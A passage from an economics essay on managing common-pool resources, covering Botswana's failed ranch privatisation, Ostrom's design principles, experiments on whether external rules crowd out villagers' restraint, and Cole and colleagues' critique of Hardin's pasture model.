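A World Bank project fenced the Nojane ranches and leased them to individuals, but by early 1979 cattle had seriously overgrazed every ranch, and some owners had taken their herds elsewhere. Field studies found that traditional cattle posts earned returns of 14–18% in many cases, compared with the 3–3.5% that World Bank documents had estimated.

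Officials mistook common property for open access. That was an error whichever game the herders were playing, so it doesn't confirm Runge's view that they were in an assurance game. Herds were also growing because of better disease control, new boreholes and government support for cattle, all of which would increase grazing on the quadratic pasture too. The old system wasn't ideal either, since it divided people into four classes, from royal relatives down to serfs.

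The failure of the ranches is puzzling at first because, as Lloyd had explained, a man who overgrazes his own field should bear the whole loss. Runge thinks the new policy made people unsure of their rights and so encouraged them to take what they could. A simpler explanation is that owners who could move their cattle elsewhere did not bear the whole loss when they ruined a ranch.

Ostrom describes similar mistakes with forests in Thailand, Niger, Nepal and India. Governments nationalised forests that villages had managed for generations, but hired too few foresters and paid them so little that many took bribes. In practice, the forests became open access.

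In a later review, Ostrom cites Lam's study of more than 100 irrigation systems in Nepal. Farmers who ran their own systems, often built from mud, rock and sticks, grew more crops and got higher yields than those who depended on government systems with concrete and iron headworks. Better management by farmers is a likely explanation, though government engineers may also have built in more difficult places.

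### Ostrom's design principles

Cole and colleagues list eight design principles that Ostrom derived from cases in which people had managed a shared resource for a long time. The resource has clear boundaries, the rules suit local conditions, and most of the people affected help make them. Monitoring is reliable, penalties start small and increase, and users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply. Outside authorities recognise the local rules. If the resource is part of a larger system, its rules fit into that system's rules.

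These principles don't depend on knowing exactly which game people are playing. Clear boundaries prevent the free entry that Gordon described, and monitoring and penalties reduce the temptation to overuse the resource in either a prisoner's dilemma or a game of chicken. Small first penalties make sense if people sometimes break a rule by accident.

Later reviews broadly support Ostrom. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) looked back over the 22 years since Hardin's article and found a surprising number of cases in which users had restricted access and made rules for sustainable use. Michael Cox and two colleagues (2010) reviewed 91 studies relevant to Ostrom's design principles and found the principles well supported.

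Such studies can't show how often local management succeeds, because researchers don't choose their cases at random. Ostrom acknowledged this about her own studies. She also limited her cases to renewable resources, each within a single country and with between 50 and 15,000 users who depended heavily on it, and excluded cases in which users could seriously harm outsiders. Her principles therefore have much less support when applied to climate change or fishing on the high seas.

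### When a weak rule displaces restraint

If everyone is purely selfish, a weak rule imposed from outside should at worst have no effect. But many people restrain themselves out of concern for others, and a rule might weaken that concern. This may have happened in the Colombian experiment in which villagers who could talk to each other harvested less than those under an outside rule.

*Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out* (Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis, 1999), an earlier draft of that study, reports results for 14 groups of eight villagers. Each villager chose how many months of the year, from zero to eight, to spend gathering firewood, which caused erosion and made everyone's water dirtier. The group would do best if each villager spent one month, but in equilibrium each would spend six.

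After the first rounds, nine groups could talk and five had a limit of one month of gathering per person. Anyone caught over the limit lost 100 points for each extra month, but inspections were so rare that the expected penalty was only 6.25 points per extra month. Purely selfish players would have reduced their gathering from six months to five and earned about 73% more.

Before the rule, the groups that later received it averaged 4.32 months gathering firewood. Their average fell below two months in the first round with the rule, but it was back up to 4.13 in the last three rounds. The villagers were gathering about as much as before, even though they now had a selfish reason to gather less. Cardenas and colleagues concluded that the rule had crowded out the villagers' concern for the group.

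| | Groups that could talk | Groups under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average months, first stage | 4.39 | 4.32 |
| Average months, second stage | 3.53 | 4.13 in the last three rounds |
| Average points per round, first stage | 370 | 403 in the last three rounds |
| Average points per round, second stage | 471 | 366 in the last three rounds |

Fines probably account for about 20 of the 37 points the villagers under the rule lost. There were also only five groups, and one behaved quite differently from the rest. Its members took less after the rule began and earned 641 points a round at the end, close to the maximum of 645, while average earnings in the other four groups fell from 373 to 296.

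Later research casts doubt on how general the effect is. Abatayo and Lynham (2016), in *Endogenous vs. exogenous regulations in the commons*, thought that earlier experiments had confused the effect of outside rules with other differences. They let some groups choose their regulations and imposed identical ones on others, and found no difference in how much people harvested. This result conflicts with the experiment described by DeCaro and colleagues, in which fines worked better when groups had voted on the rule.

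Payments may work differently from fines. Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg (2025), in *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior*, combined experiments in which 2,894 natural resource users made 44,540 conservation decisions. Payments increased conservation and, on average, did not crowd out participants' willingness to conserve.

Ostrom (2000), in *Crowding out Citizenship*, argues that the belief that people always need outside incentives rests on a single model of rational behaviour. That is a fair criticism of anyone who assumes that all users are selfish, but the evidence on crowding out is too mixed to show that outside rules usually make things worse.

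### The rules Hardin took for granted

Hardin's pasture has more rules than he mentioned. Cole and colleagues point out that his herdsmen own their cattle, keep all the money from selling them, and may take whatever grass the animals eat. They also need a market, which depends on money and a way to enforce contracts. Changing one of these rules might prevent the tragedy even if the pasture stays open to all. For example, if anyone could claim a cow that its owner had let loose, few people would graze their cattle there.

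Herders could also share the proceeds. Suppose ten herders on the linear pasture split the money from every added animal equally. The owner would get 0.1 and bear 0.2 in damage, so he would not add it. With N herders, he would gain 1/N and lose d/N, so he would add an animal only if d were below 1, which is also the condition for the group to benefit. Cole and colleagues mention community forests in China and Nepal where communities share the benefits of the harvest. But a herder who gets only a tenth of the proceeds has little reason to take good care of the animal.

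They also criticise Ostrom's 2007 analysis of Hardin's pasture for treating the pasture as if it had no institutions. Their own claim about markets is less secure, because they concede that enough families keeping cattle only for their own use could ruin a pasture, though they consider this much less likely.

They advise examining existing rules before adding new ones. Botswana, for instance, benefited from a 90% rebate on European tariffs on its beef, which made larger herds more profitable. On the quadratic pasture, a government subsidy of 30 per animal would lead two herders to keep 50 animals each instead of 40, and the value of the pasture, excluding the subsidy, would fall from 3,200 to 2,000. Ending the subsidy would bring the herd back to 80 without fences or inspectors, but reducing it to 60 would still require a tax, a quota or an enforceable agreement.
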